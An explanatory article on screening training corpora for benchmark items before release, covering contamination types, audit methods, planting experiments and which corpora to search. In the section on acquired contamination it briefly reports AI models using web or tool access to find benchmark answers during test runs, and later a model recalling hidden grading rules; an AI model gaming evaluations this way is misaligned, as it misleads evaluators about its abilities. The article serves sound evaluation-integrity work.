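# Screening training corpora for benchmark content before a benchmark is released

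## What benchmark contamination is and when it can be checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure some ability, such as solving school mathematics problems or writing short programs. Each question or task, with its answer or scoring rule, is an *item*, and the usual score is the share of items the model gets right. A *training corpus* is the text or other data a model learns from, either in the long first stage, called pretraining, or in the later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant. Pretraining corpora for large language models contain trillions of words, mostly from the public web, where benchmarks also appear. A test question, often with its answer, can therefore end up in the training corpus, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of the ability.

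*Screening* means searching training corpora or the web for a benchmark's items, or for their source material, before the builders release the benchmark. The main advantage of screening this early is that the builders can still easily drop, rewrite or hold back an item. After release, they no longer control the copies, and other people have published scores that depend on the items staying the same.

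*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually want to know generalized accuracy, but a model that has memorized the benchmark's questions can have high benchmark accuracy and low generalized accuracy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluation bodies, warns that training on a benchmark's format alone may also raise scores.

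Definitions of contamination vary in breadth. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) starts from a simple definition, in which the training set and the test set share at least one element. Read literally, this excludes a reworded test question and a medical report that someone used to write the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination as information about an item's answer reaching a model by a route other than the ability the builders want to measure. Under this definition, looking up an answer during the test is contamination, even though training played no part. Prior exposure alone is not enough, since a test of factual recall presupposes that the model has met the facts.

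### How items reach a training corpus

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 46 terabytes of internet text and looked for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item's text into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and counted how many pieces occur in the corpus. Each piece is an *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive words, tokens (the word fragments that models process) or characters. An item's *overlap score* is the share of its pieces found in the corpus. They label an item "dirty" if it scores at least 80%, so an item with 34 of its 40 pieces in the corpus, a score of 85%, is dirty.

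Some dirty items were then traced to real web pages. The 2024 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, were on the website that publishes the exams, so the benchmark's builders had taken them from the web. Most of the hits for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had reused the questions and put deliberate errors into the solutions. A blogger had published a sample question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with permission. A research paper had used an OpenBookQA question as a worked example and included the correct option. One question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, coincided with a question on a site of multiple-choice exercises.

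Benchmark questions found in web corpora usually appear with their answers. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, 82.6% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, compared with 58% in a raw crawl from January 2025. These figures are estimates because a language model classified the items. *Gaperon* (2025) traces one such leak from a website carrying MMLU questions and answers, through DCLM, into the pretraining data of the open model OLMo 2.

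Code benchmarks spread especially easily because they are small and programmers copy whole repositories. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Every prompt occurred at least 43 times, and the median was 99.

Benchmark content can also enter training corpora less visibly through synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. Matton and colleagues found many prompts equivalent to HumanEval's in evol-instruct, a popular set of model-written programming exercises. When they added it to a Cohere model's fine-tuning data, the HumanEval score rose by 9%, but the score on a newly written benchmark did not change. They leave open whether HumanEval had leaked into the dataset or whether its 110,000 exercises cover most possible short Python problems.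 *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports little overlap in rephrased web text. In the worst configuration, only 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents shared a 10-gram with any benchmark item. However, rephrasing can reword benchmark items, and a 10-gram search misses reworded items.

Evaluating a model can also leak the benchmark, because companies that serve models over the internet may train on what users type. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, point out that these companies have a commercial reason to do so wherever the model performs badly. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces.

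### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails to stop it. They first separate information that reaches the model in training from information that reaches it during the test run. They then divide the training cases by what the information is about: the item, the item's source, the event that settled its answer, or the general population of such items. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to a search before release.

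| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Can a search before release find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | A crawl picks up a repository of HumanEval problems with solutions | Yes, where copies already exist |
| Derivative | The item's source document | A private genomics benchmark draws on published case reports that are in web crawls | Yes, if the builders search for the source as well as the item |
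| Temporal | An outcome that became known before training ended | An item asks for a prediction of which gene causes a disease, and the corpus reports the discovery | Partly: a search can show that the outcome is already public |
| Distributional | A familiar template | A new word problem follows a pattern so common that the model fails once names and numbers change | Partly: a search can turn up close relatives of the item |
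| Acquired | The answer, during the test run | A model with web access finds the benchmark and its answers online | No |

Contamination is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. A paraphrase or translation of a leaked item is therefore direct. The AIME questions fit this rule badly, because the items themselves are in the corpus but the benchmark's builders could not have kept them out through secrecy. This case is central to screening, because if the draft has stayed private, any copy a search finds must have come from somewhere else, most likely from the page an item writer was using.

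Derivative contamination needs a different query because a question may share no wording with the case report it is based on. Builders therefore have to record each item's sources and search the corpus for those. In 2023, Sainz and colleagues described much the same problem, which they called "raw text contamination". Their example was a dataset made from Wikipedia, which is in nearly every pretraining corpus.

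Temporal contamination depends less on an item's text than on whether the outcome it asks about became known before the *training cutoff*, the date after which no data entered the model's training corpus. A new item that overlaps with no existing text can still ask about a fact the model learned in training. Developers report their own cutoffs, and outsiders cannot verify them.

The distributional type has no clear boundary with ordinary learning and is the hardest to pin down. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied *semantic duplicates*, texts with the same content as a benchmark item in different words. For example, one benchmark problem asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and the corpus contained a function that does the same thing with different code and a different description. If such a text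 was derived from the item, it is direct contamination. If another programmer wrote it independently, it belongs with the distributional type. A search finds both and cannot always tell them apart. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were semantic duplicates of items from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, about the rate they had estimated for real corpora. Scores on *other* MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Training on closely related texts can therefore raise a model's score on an item even when the corpus contains no duplicate of that item. Checking for this effect in a particular model requires changing the names and numbers in the items and measuring how far its score falls, which takes a model as well as a corpus.

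Screening cannot detect acquired contamination, because it happens during a test run and is not a property of the benchmark. The same model's score on the same items can be sound with the network off and worthless with it on. The test environment may also contain the answer, for instance in a code repository whose version history includes the fix the model is supposed to write. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe models using their tools to cheat as a risk that their own center and other evaluators have found in practice. Whoever runs the test has to check the transcript and report the result with the score, which is why Angulo and colleagues attach their disclosure form to scores and not to benchmarks. They also stress that a private test set prevents only direct contamination.

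The categories are useful vocabulary, but their boundaries are not settled. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders judge whether published evaluations addressed each type. In the main round, the coders agreed on acquired contamination for 55% of the documents, and many of their disagreements were about whether the category applied at all.

### When each check happens

The stages below follow one benchmark and one model trained after its release.

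| Stage | What happens | Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Builders write or collect items | Screening | The builders |
| Release | Some or all of the items go public | Last chance to screen | The builders |
| Crawling | Crawlers copy the benchmark and pages that quote it | Repeat searches of new crawls | Anyone with a searchable copy |
| Corpus preparation | A developer gathers and filters data, up to the training cutoff | Decontamination | The developer |
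| Training | The model learns from what is left | None from outside | – |
| Scoring | An evaluator runs the model on the items | Transcript review, for acquired contamination | The evaluator |
| After scoring | Scores circulate | Contamination audit | The developer, or outsiders with access to the model or its corpus |

Real schedules are less orderly, because crawling never stops and evaluators also run new benchmarks on models trained before the drafting began. Benchmark builders could in principle screen the text those older models were trained on. But most developers do not disclose their corpora, so builders search a *proxy corpus*, an open corpus used in place of the undisclosed ones.

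A clean screen of one corpus does not show that later models' training data is also clean. GSM8K came out in 2021. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 of its questions and found none that were dirty in the Pile, a corpus of text up to 2020, and 0.2% that were dirty in DCLM-baseline, which runs to 2022. The share was 5.5% in the January 2025 crawl and 0.8% in the next one, so a single crawl is a noisy sample of what is online.

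At release, benchmark builders can keep some items private for use in later tests, as a *held-out set*. They can also put a *canary string*, a unique random string, in the public files so that anyone can find copies and filter them out.

*Decontamination* is the removal from a training corpus of documents that match benchmark items. It is up to model developers, who can only do it for benchmarks they know about. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussion threads can remain after exact copies have been removed. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had confirmed in the corpus of the open model Olmo 3. Exact copies can also remain. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in data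 for a late stage of Olmo 3's training, an error Olmo 3's developers have since fixed.

A *contamination audit* checks, after a benchmark is released, whether a trained model or its corpus contained the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) audited four base models, which have been through pretraining only. It gave each model a few solved examples and one question, let the model continue past its answer, and counted any further item as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including typing errors, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When every leaked item was marked wrong, the Baidu model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first of the four to last. Since no part of the reproduced items was in the prompt, the positive results are about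 as direct as evidence from a model's output can be. A low count is much weaker evidence that a benchmark was absent from training, because a model can learn from an item without ever reciting it in full.

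## Deciding whether to screen early or audit later

Screening takes time that benchmark builders could spend writing more items. A builder who skips it can hope that auditors will catch any contamination after release. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how well audits work without access to the training corpus and how much a few leaked copies raise a score.

### What builders gain by searching early

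Deleting items after release breaks comparisons with published scores, and it can also change how hard the test is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, gives an example from a set of word-reversal puzzles. OpenAI removed the items that overlapped with the training data to see whether the score would change. Many of the removed items were palindromes such as "kayak", which are trivial to reverse. The remaining puzzles were harder, so the comparison falsely suggested memorization.

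A search also returns a document that a person can read. In the GPT-3 study, the overlap search flagged more than 90% of the items in the reading-comprehension benchmarks QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match the team inspected, the corpus contained the passage but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 could have learned background information from these passages, but not the answers to specific questions. An auditor who sees only a model's output cannot directly tell whether the corpus contained the answers or only the passages.

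The GPT-3 paper is also the best-known case of contamination found too late to fix. OpenAI tried to remove every overlap between its training data and the paper's benchmarks, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, the team built a "clean" subset of each benchmark by dropping any item that shared a 13-gram with the training data, and compared GPT-3's score on that subset with its score on the whole benchmark. The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. OpenAI marked its PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk and left out five language-modeling datasets because the training data contained almost all of their text.

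This workaround cannot fully replace a clean training run, because the clean subset may be easier or harder than the rest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the search flagged 29% of the items, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the clean subset. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, but could not prove it.

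PIQA is also the case where screening by the benchmark's builders would have helped most. The test set came out after OpenAI had assembled its training data, and the builders kept the answers secret. The test set still overlapped with that data because crowd workers had written items from web pages already in the crawl. If the builders had searched a crawl for their draft items, they would probably have found those pages.

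A similar accident happened six years later. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that material derived from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, had entered the model's training data. The data pipeline selected parts of a dataset by name, and it included GPQA's evaluation questions, which were labeled "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that phase of training but didn't notice the leak, because the material was paraphrased and heavily diluted and the score rose gradually, which looked like real improvement. The error was discovered only after the first version of the report was published. The developers now check each dataset against a list of permitted parts and run an n-gram search over the final training mix. The n-gram search alone might have missed these paraphrases.

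Screening by builders can only reduce the number of items that depend on a developer's filter working. It would not have prevented either developer's mistake.

### How well audits work without the training corpus

An outside auditor usually has the model or paid access to it, but not the training corpus. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a test that doesn't need the corpus and relies on the order in which a benchmark lists its items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than shuffled orders, while a model that memorized part of the file may do so.

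In the simplest form of the test, the auditor joins all the items into one long text, records the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the items shuffled. If the model never saw the file, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffled orders. To get stronger evidence from fewer shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the benchmark into blocks of neighboring items, compared the published order with the average shuffled order inside each block, and tested whether the differences were above zero overall. The method limits the rate of false alarms without any knowledge of the training data.

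To measure how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They planted ten test sets of up to about 1,000 items each in the training data, with 1 to 100 copies of each set. The test detected every set with at least ten copies, and sometimes a set with only two. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

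That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the test detects a benchmark only if the model learned it as a file. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the test misses paraphrases, copies in another format, and items that leaked one at a time. Items that leak through blog posts and exercise sites tend to leak that way.

#### Detecting individual items

Other methods try to judge single items. Most rely on likelihood, on the theory that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. Braun reports that Liu and colleagues tested such methods on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Six likelihood-based methods scored between 46.1% and 53.0% for a benchmark planted once,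 and between 48.8% and 50.0% for one planted twice. Liu and colleagues' own method, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, scored 54.0% and 51.9% respectively.

Some published detectors have scored much better, but often on flawed tests. Das and colleagues, cited by Braun, showed that a classifier with no access to the model could do well on several popular test sets for these methods. The "seen" texts in those sets were older than the "unseen" ones, so the classifier could tell them apart by topic and style.

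Braun tried to repair the activation method by subtracting the separation caused by such surface differences. The repaired method worked on simulated data, but on real models the correction varied more from run to run than the chance variation that the result had to exceed. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the extra uncertainty. The method also failed to detect the planted benchmarks at either one or two copies. Braun leaves open whether models carry a readable internal sign of familiarity.

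#### Detecting whole benchmarks

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that pool weak evidence over a whole benchmark, which should make auditing easier. They ran the methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the training data contained. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

The details are more useful than the average. One part of the study used 32 cases from the Pile, a public corpus, and the model had trained on the text in exactly half of them. The results were:

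| Method | How it works | Correct verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect set with similar text that the model has certainly not seen | 28 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model other items from the set makes it less confident | 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect set with an artificial imitation of it | 12 |

CoDeC returned "trained on" in all 32 cases, so its 16 correct verdicts are worthless here. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was correct in 23 of the 32 cases when its text generator could learn from nearly the full corpus. An ordinary benchmark does not contain enough text for that.

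LLM Dataset Inference depends on having a suitable comparison set, even though it looks reliable in the table. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a benchmark's public test questions as the comparison for its public training questions, the method wrongly flagged all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 as trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP. Small differences in style or difficulty between the two sets may be enough to cause this error. The method also missed the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models they tested.

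#### What a negative audit means

An audit can come back negative because the benchmark is clean or because the audit was too weak to notice. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Suppose that an auditor tests m items and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest leaked share that the audit would catch 80% of the time is roughly

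α ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here e measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items. It is the gap between the detector's average scores on the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. With e = 0.5, α is 39% for a benchmark of 164 items, the size of HumanEval, and 16% for one of 1,000 items. Such a detector could therefore easily miss a leak of 5% of the items.

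Even these figures are optimistic. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula in nine setups that met their validity conditions. Audits sized by the formula should have caught the leak 80% of the time, but they caught it only 1% to 74% of the time, depending on the setup.

Auditors can estimate e only if they have some items that were certainly in the model's training data and comparable items that certainly were not. Shihab and colleagues note that outside auditors of closed models generally have neither. Detection also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model on 200 question-answering items, with four copies of each, and measured the standardized gap between seen and unseen items. The gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with scrambled word order. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable gap.

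#### Where late audits succeed

Positive results can still be convincing. In the recitation test from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Baidu's base model reproduced 80.1% of the items in GSM8K and 34.6% of those in the main GPQA set, including their answers.

The same study looked for leaks in later training stages, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks whose grading tests are hidden from the model. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are partly textbook knowledge, so this example is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. An automatic judge found at least one hidden rule in K3.1 Pro's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, and in Kimi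 K3's lists for 6.

Auditors can also change the items and see whether the score drops. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code were slightly different. A drop like this shows that the original score overstated the model's general skill, but it does not show that the items leaked, because heavy training on similar tasks could have the same effect.

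*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* tests for contamination indirectly. Several copies of a model each garble a question, and another copy answers from the garbled versions. Garbling should not help, so if the model scores higher than it does when the question is relayed faithfully, the fragments may have triggered recall of a memorized question. Several models showed such gains. However, the test used only 100 questions, and several garbled versions together can preserve more of a question than one faithful relay does, so contamination is only one possible explanation.

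### How much leaked items raise scores

Screening and auditing are worth much effort only if a few copies of a benchmark item in the training corpus affect a model's score. The cleanest evidence on this comes from researchers who plant benchmark items in a training corpus and compare the model's scores on planted and unplanted items.

For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025, first posted in 2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues combined questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They held back 10,000 questions and scattered the rest through the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. The accuracies below come from one set of runs, which followed the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. This rule gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing.

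| Model size | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added more than 15 percentage points in the two larger models. Bordt and colleagues infer from this that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

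But the effect shrank with longer training. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length and no measurable amount at 15 times. In another run, they planted the questions only in an early stretch of training. After further training on clean data equal to five times the Chinchilla length, even the questions planted 144 times had lost their advantage. They also found that showing benchmark questions four times to a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a larger open model, raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. This matters because developers now train far beyond the Chinchilla length. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained for more than ten times that length.

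Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, studied how test set contamination affects scores when a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from options. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies had little effect on the share of correct answers. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies they reached a ceiling.

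These models had memorized solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero at every level of contamination. The gains also depended on a setting in the main tests, which turned off the randomness models normally use to pick each word. With randomness, one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution, and at a common amount of it, scores at 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of an uncontaminated model.

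The two studies disagree about the effect of a small number of copies, probably in large part because they use different types of question. In a multiple-choice test, a faint memory can be enough for the model to pick the right option, while a written solution has to stay correct for tens or hundreds of words. Builders of multiple-choice benchmarks therefore have more reason to worry about a few copies.

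Models can still learn from a few copies of a test set when their scores are low. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the reference solutions. With one copy of the test set in their training data, almost all of them predicted the solutions better than an uncontaminated model would with unlimited computing, according to the trend the researchers fitted. That comparison depends on extending the trend far beyond their data.

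The copies in this study also added a lot of test data to the training corpus. MATH's test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on roughly 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. The models were too small to solve MATH problems unaided. A stronger model might need to remember only part of a solution to finish a problem, and these experiments cannot rule that out.

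#### Whether fading makes screening unnecessary

The results of Bordt and colleagues would justify skipping screening only if leaked items always appeared early in training and never again. Items from popular benchmarks do not follow this pattern. Copies of HumanEval's prompts are all over GitHub, and Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for items that recur throughout training.

Leaked items may also be concentrated near the end of training, when the model has little time left to forget them. *Gaperon* reports that the automatic filters developers use to select high-quality web text tend to give leaked benchmark items very high ratings. Many developers, including Gaperon's, save more of their highest-rated text for the later phases of training. Gaperon's developers also tested late contamination by deliberately continuing to train their models on a mix that included benchmark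 test sets. This raised weak scores to competitive levels, including on some benchmarks that were not in the mix. However, even when test sets made up 75% of the mix, the models only moderately outperformed other open models.

Planting experiments can also understate the effect, because the training data may contain near-copies of the "unseen" questions. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all of the commonly used benchmarks and had to filter them out. *Hubble* (2025) reports the same problem in ELLie, a language test made of nearly identical pairs. Some versions of a sentence were planted in the training data 16 times, while versions that differed by only a few words were supposed to be absent.

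A builder who finds a match before release cannot predict how much it will matter. It might add several points to one model's score and nothing to another's. Replacing the matching item usually takes little work at that stage, so it makes sense to replace it without waiting to find out how much the match matters.

### Objections to screening

**Benchmark builders cannot search the corpora that matter most.** The leading developers keep their training data secret, and finding no match in an open corpus is weak evidence that an item is absent from licensed books, private datasets or users' conversations. Finding a match is more informative, because text in an open web crawl was on the public web, which closed developers also crawl. Secrecy hinders audits at least as much, since an outside auditor lacks both the corpus and the known seen and unseen items needed to calibrate a detector.

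Developers could avoid this problem by searching their own data, and some do. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scan of all the training data for an open family of models. The scan found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any one part of the data. But the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, and no developer's list would include a benchmark that is still in draft. The *K2-Horizon* developers also say that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

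A benchmark that is clean at release may be in next month's crawl if its builders publish it in full, as GSM8K's did. Screening does not protect items after release, but it can find items that were already online when their authors wrote them. Hiding the file or adding a canary string would not remove those older copies. A dated search also gives auditors a baseline, so when a copy turns up later, they can check whether it was there before release.

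For a test whose results will matter a lot, keeping the items private or renewing them regularly may well do more good than screening a public benchmark once. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes both approaches. Builders of "living benchmarks" keep updating the items, while private tests stay on a server to which developers submit their models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives LiveBench as an example of a benchmark that limits contamination by drawing on recent sources.

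Private tests and renewed tests still need screening. Private items can come from public documents, as some of PIQA's did, and Angulo and colleagues consider this widespread in fields such as clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity. Each new batch of a renewed test can also contain copies of older questions. Screening a few hundred new items takes much less work than writing them.

### When to use each approach

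The best use of a limited budget depends mainly on whether the items can still change and who has the training data.

| Situation | Where to put the effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark based on web pages or published documents | Screening | Copies may already exist, and builders can still replace items |
| A new multiple-choice benchmark | Screening, with little tolerance for matches | A few copies can noticeably raise scores |
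| A benchmark that has been public for years | Audits of each model, or a new benchmark | Builders cannot recall the copies |
| A developer testing its own model | A search of the full training corpus before training | The developer has the text and does not need to guess |
| A surprisingly high score from an open model | Recitation tests and modified items | A clear positive result is strong evidence |
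| A surprisingly high score from a closed model | Modified or newly written items | Most statistical tests need probabilities or reference items that outsiders lack |

Most benchmarks that people use for long will need both early screening and later audits. Screening cannot detect leaks that happen afterward, such as hidden grading rules entering a model's later training data. Audits can sometimes detect these leaks, but they often miss small ones, and by the time an audit is run, people have already relied on the scores.

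Builders can also make later audits much more reliable while preparing a release. Shuffling the items before publishing the file makes Oren and colleagues' order test valid for that benchmark. Setting aside a random share of the items gives auditors the kind of comparison set that LLM Dataset Inference requires. Braun recommends reserving this set during construction, because writing a matching set years later is expensive and auditors then have to defend how well it matches.

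## Choosing which corpora and web sources to search

Benchmark builders cannot access the secret corpora used to train the leading models, so they have to choose among substitutes: open pretraining corpora, recent snapshots from Common Crawl (a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web), published datasets for the later training stages, existing benchmarks, and the live web. Each covers only part of what a model may have learned from.

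| Where to search | What it stands in for | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pretraining corpora | The filtered web text in closed corpora | Licensed and private data, and anything newer than the corpus | Free through hosted search tools; days of computing and terabytes of disk for a private index |
| Recent Common Crawl snapshots | Web pages that future corpora will draw on | Pages the crawler skipped that time | Up to two weeks on one large machine per snapshot |
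| Open post-training datasets | The exercises that turn a raw model into an assistant | Developers' private exercises and users' conversations | Low, because the datasets are small enough to search in full |
| Existing benchmarks | Older test items that writers may have reused | Everything that is not a benchmark | Very low |
| The live web | Pages that any developer could crawl | Deleted pages, and pages the search service does not return | A fee per query, and a risk of leaking the items |

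### Pretraining corpora and web crawls

Open pretraining corpora resemble closed ones mainly because both draw heavily on Common Crawl. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA. Developers have since become less open about their data mixtures, so the share in current models may be quite different.

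As with GSM8K, the share of dirty items in other benchmarks varies widely between snapshots, so a single snapshot is a poor substitute for a corpus that combines many. Xu and colleagues found that 32.6% of the items they checked from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, which draws on about a decade of crawls. The figure was 11.9% in one snapshot from early 2025 and 4.0% in the next. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.6% to 7.8% between the same two snapshots. A builder who searched only one of these snapshots could have missed most of the copies.

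Older corpora, by contrast, cannot contain recent pages. DCLM-baseline stops in 2022, so searching it would not find the 2024 AIME questions, while the January 2025 snapshot contained three of the 30. It makes sense to search one large accumulated corpus for older material and at least two recent snapshots for newer pages.

The work involved depends on whether the builder needs a private index, a data structure that allows searches without rereading all the text. Xu and colleagues indexed the 16.7 terabytes of DCLM-baseline in 12.6 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and the index took up 7.5 terabytes. Each Common Crawl snapshot took 11 to 14 days, and they estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Once built, the index stays on disk, needs little memory, and returns counts within seconds. They also offer a free hosted version, but using it means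 sending the benchmark items to someone else's server.

### Post-training datasets

After pretraining, developers train models on much smaller collections of exercises, example answers and preferences between answers. Little training follows this stage, so the effect of any leaked benchmark items has little time to fade. Spiesberger and colleagues found ZebraLogic puzzles in an Olmo 3 dataset for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. A search of web text alone would have missed the copies in that dataset.

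Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training datasets and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, in every post-training dataset they examined. The text they searched came to about 260 gigabytes, and preparing it for a search by meaning took two days on eight H100 GPUs. An exact search of the same text needs far less computing.

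Open post-training datasets are a weak guide to what closed developers use, because the datasets don't include private exercises written by contractors. They are most useful for finding items that resemble popular mathematics and programming exercises, since developers often reuse and rewrite one another's public collections.

### Existing benchmarks

New benchmarks sometimes contain questions from earlier ones, either because a writer copied a question or because two writers used the same source. Comparing the draft with earlier benchmarks quickly finds these questions. Copies of well-known benchmarks are common in training data, so a match suggests contamination even without a corpus search.

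*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) presents a benchmark of 228 tasks that ask an AI agent to search the Korean web and fill in a complete table, for example of every provincial leader elected in two rounds of local elections. Jeong compared every question with 5,744 questions from eight evaluation sets, including the web-search benchmarks WideSearch and K-BrowseComp, using two measures of shared text and one of shared answers. No question reached the threshold of 0.6 on any measure, and Jeong took this as confirmation that the questions were new.

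The questions are probably new relative to those eight sets, at least in wording, but the comparison did not cover any training corpus or web page. It was also likely to miss translations, because a Korean translation of an English or Chinese question would share almost no text with the original. The answer comparison might catch some translations, though names of people and places are also written differently in different languages.

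Jeong used a separate test for memorization, rejecting any table whose contents a model could reproduce without searching. This test reflects the model's own training data, including the parts that outsiders can't search. But it applies only to the model tested, and, as in the recitation audits, failure to reproduce a table is weak evidence that the table wasn't in the training data.

Builders who adapt items from an older benchmark can also look up that benchmark in a public database of contamination reports. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) describes one with 566 entries, covering 91 datasets and 42 contaminated corpora or models. Some entries report that a search found nothing. The 2024 report is too old to show that a benchmark is still clean, but an entry that reports contamination is a good reason not to reuse that benchmark's items.

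### The live web

A search engine covers many pages that no open corpus contains and can also find near matches. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) presents an automatic web check for multiple-choice questions and tests it against human searchers. The program sends a question and its correct answer to a search service, and a language model judges from the results whether the question appears there word for word or nearly so. A page that merely contains the relevant fact does not count.

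For the test, people searched for 229 questions on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave. The best automatic combination, Google's search service with GPT-5 as the judge, matched the human verdicts on 71% of the questions. Of the questions it flagged, 86% were online (its precision), but the published scores imply that it flagged only about 56% of the questions that were online (its recall).

A match from this check is therefore fairly strong evidence that a question is online, but a negative result is not strong evidence that it is absent. People had found 54% of the test questions online. Based on the same scores, they had found about 36% of the questions that the automatic check passed as clean.

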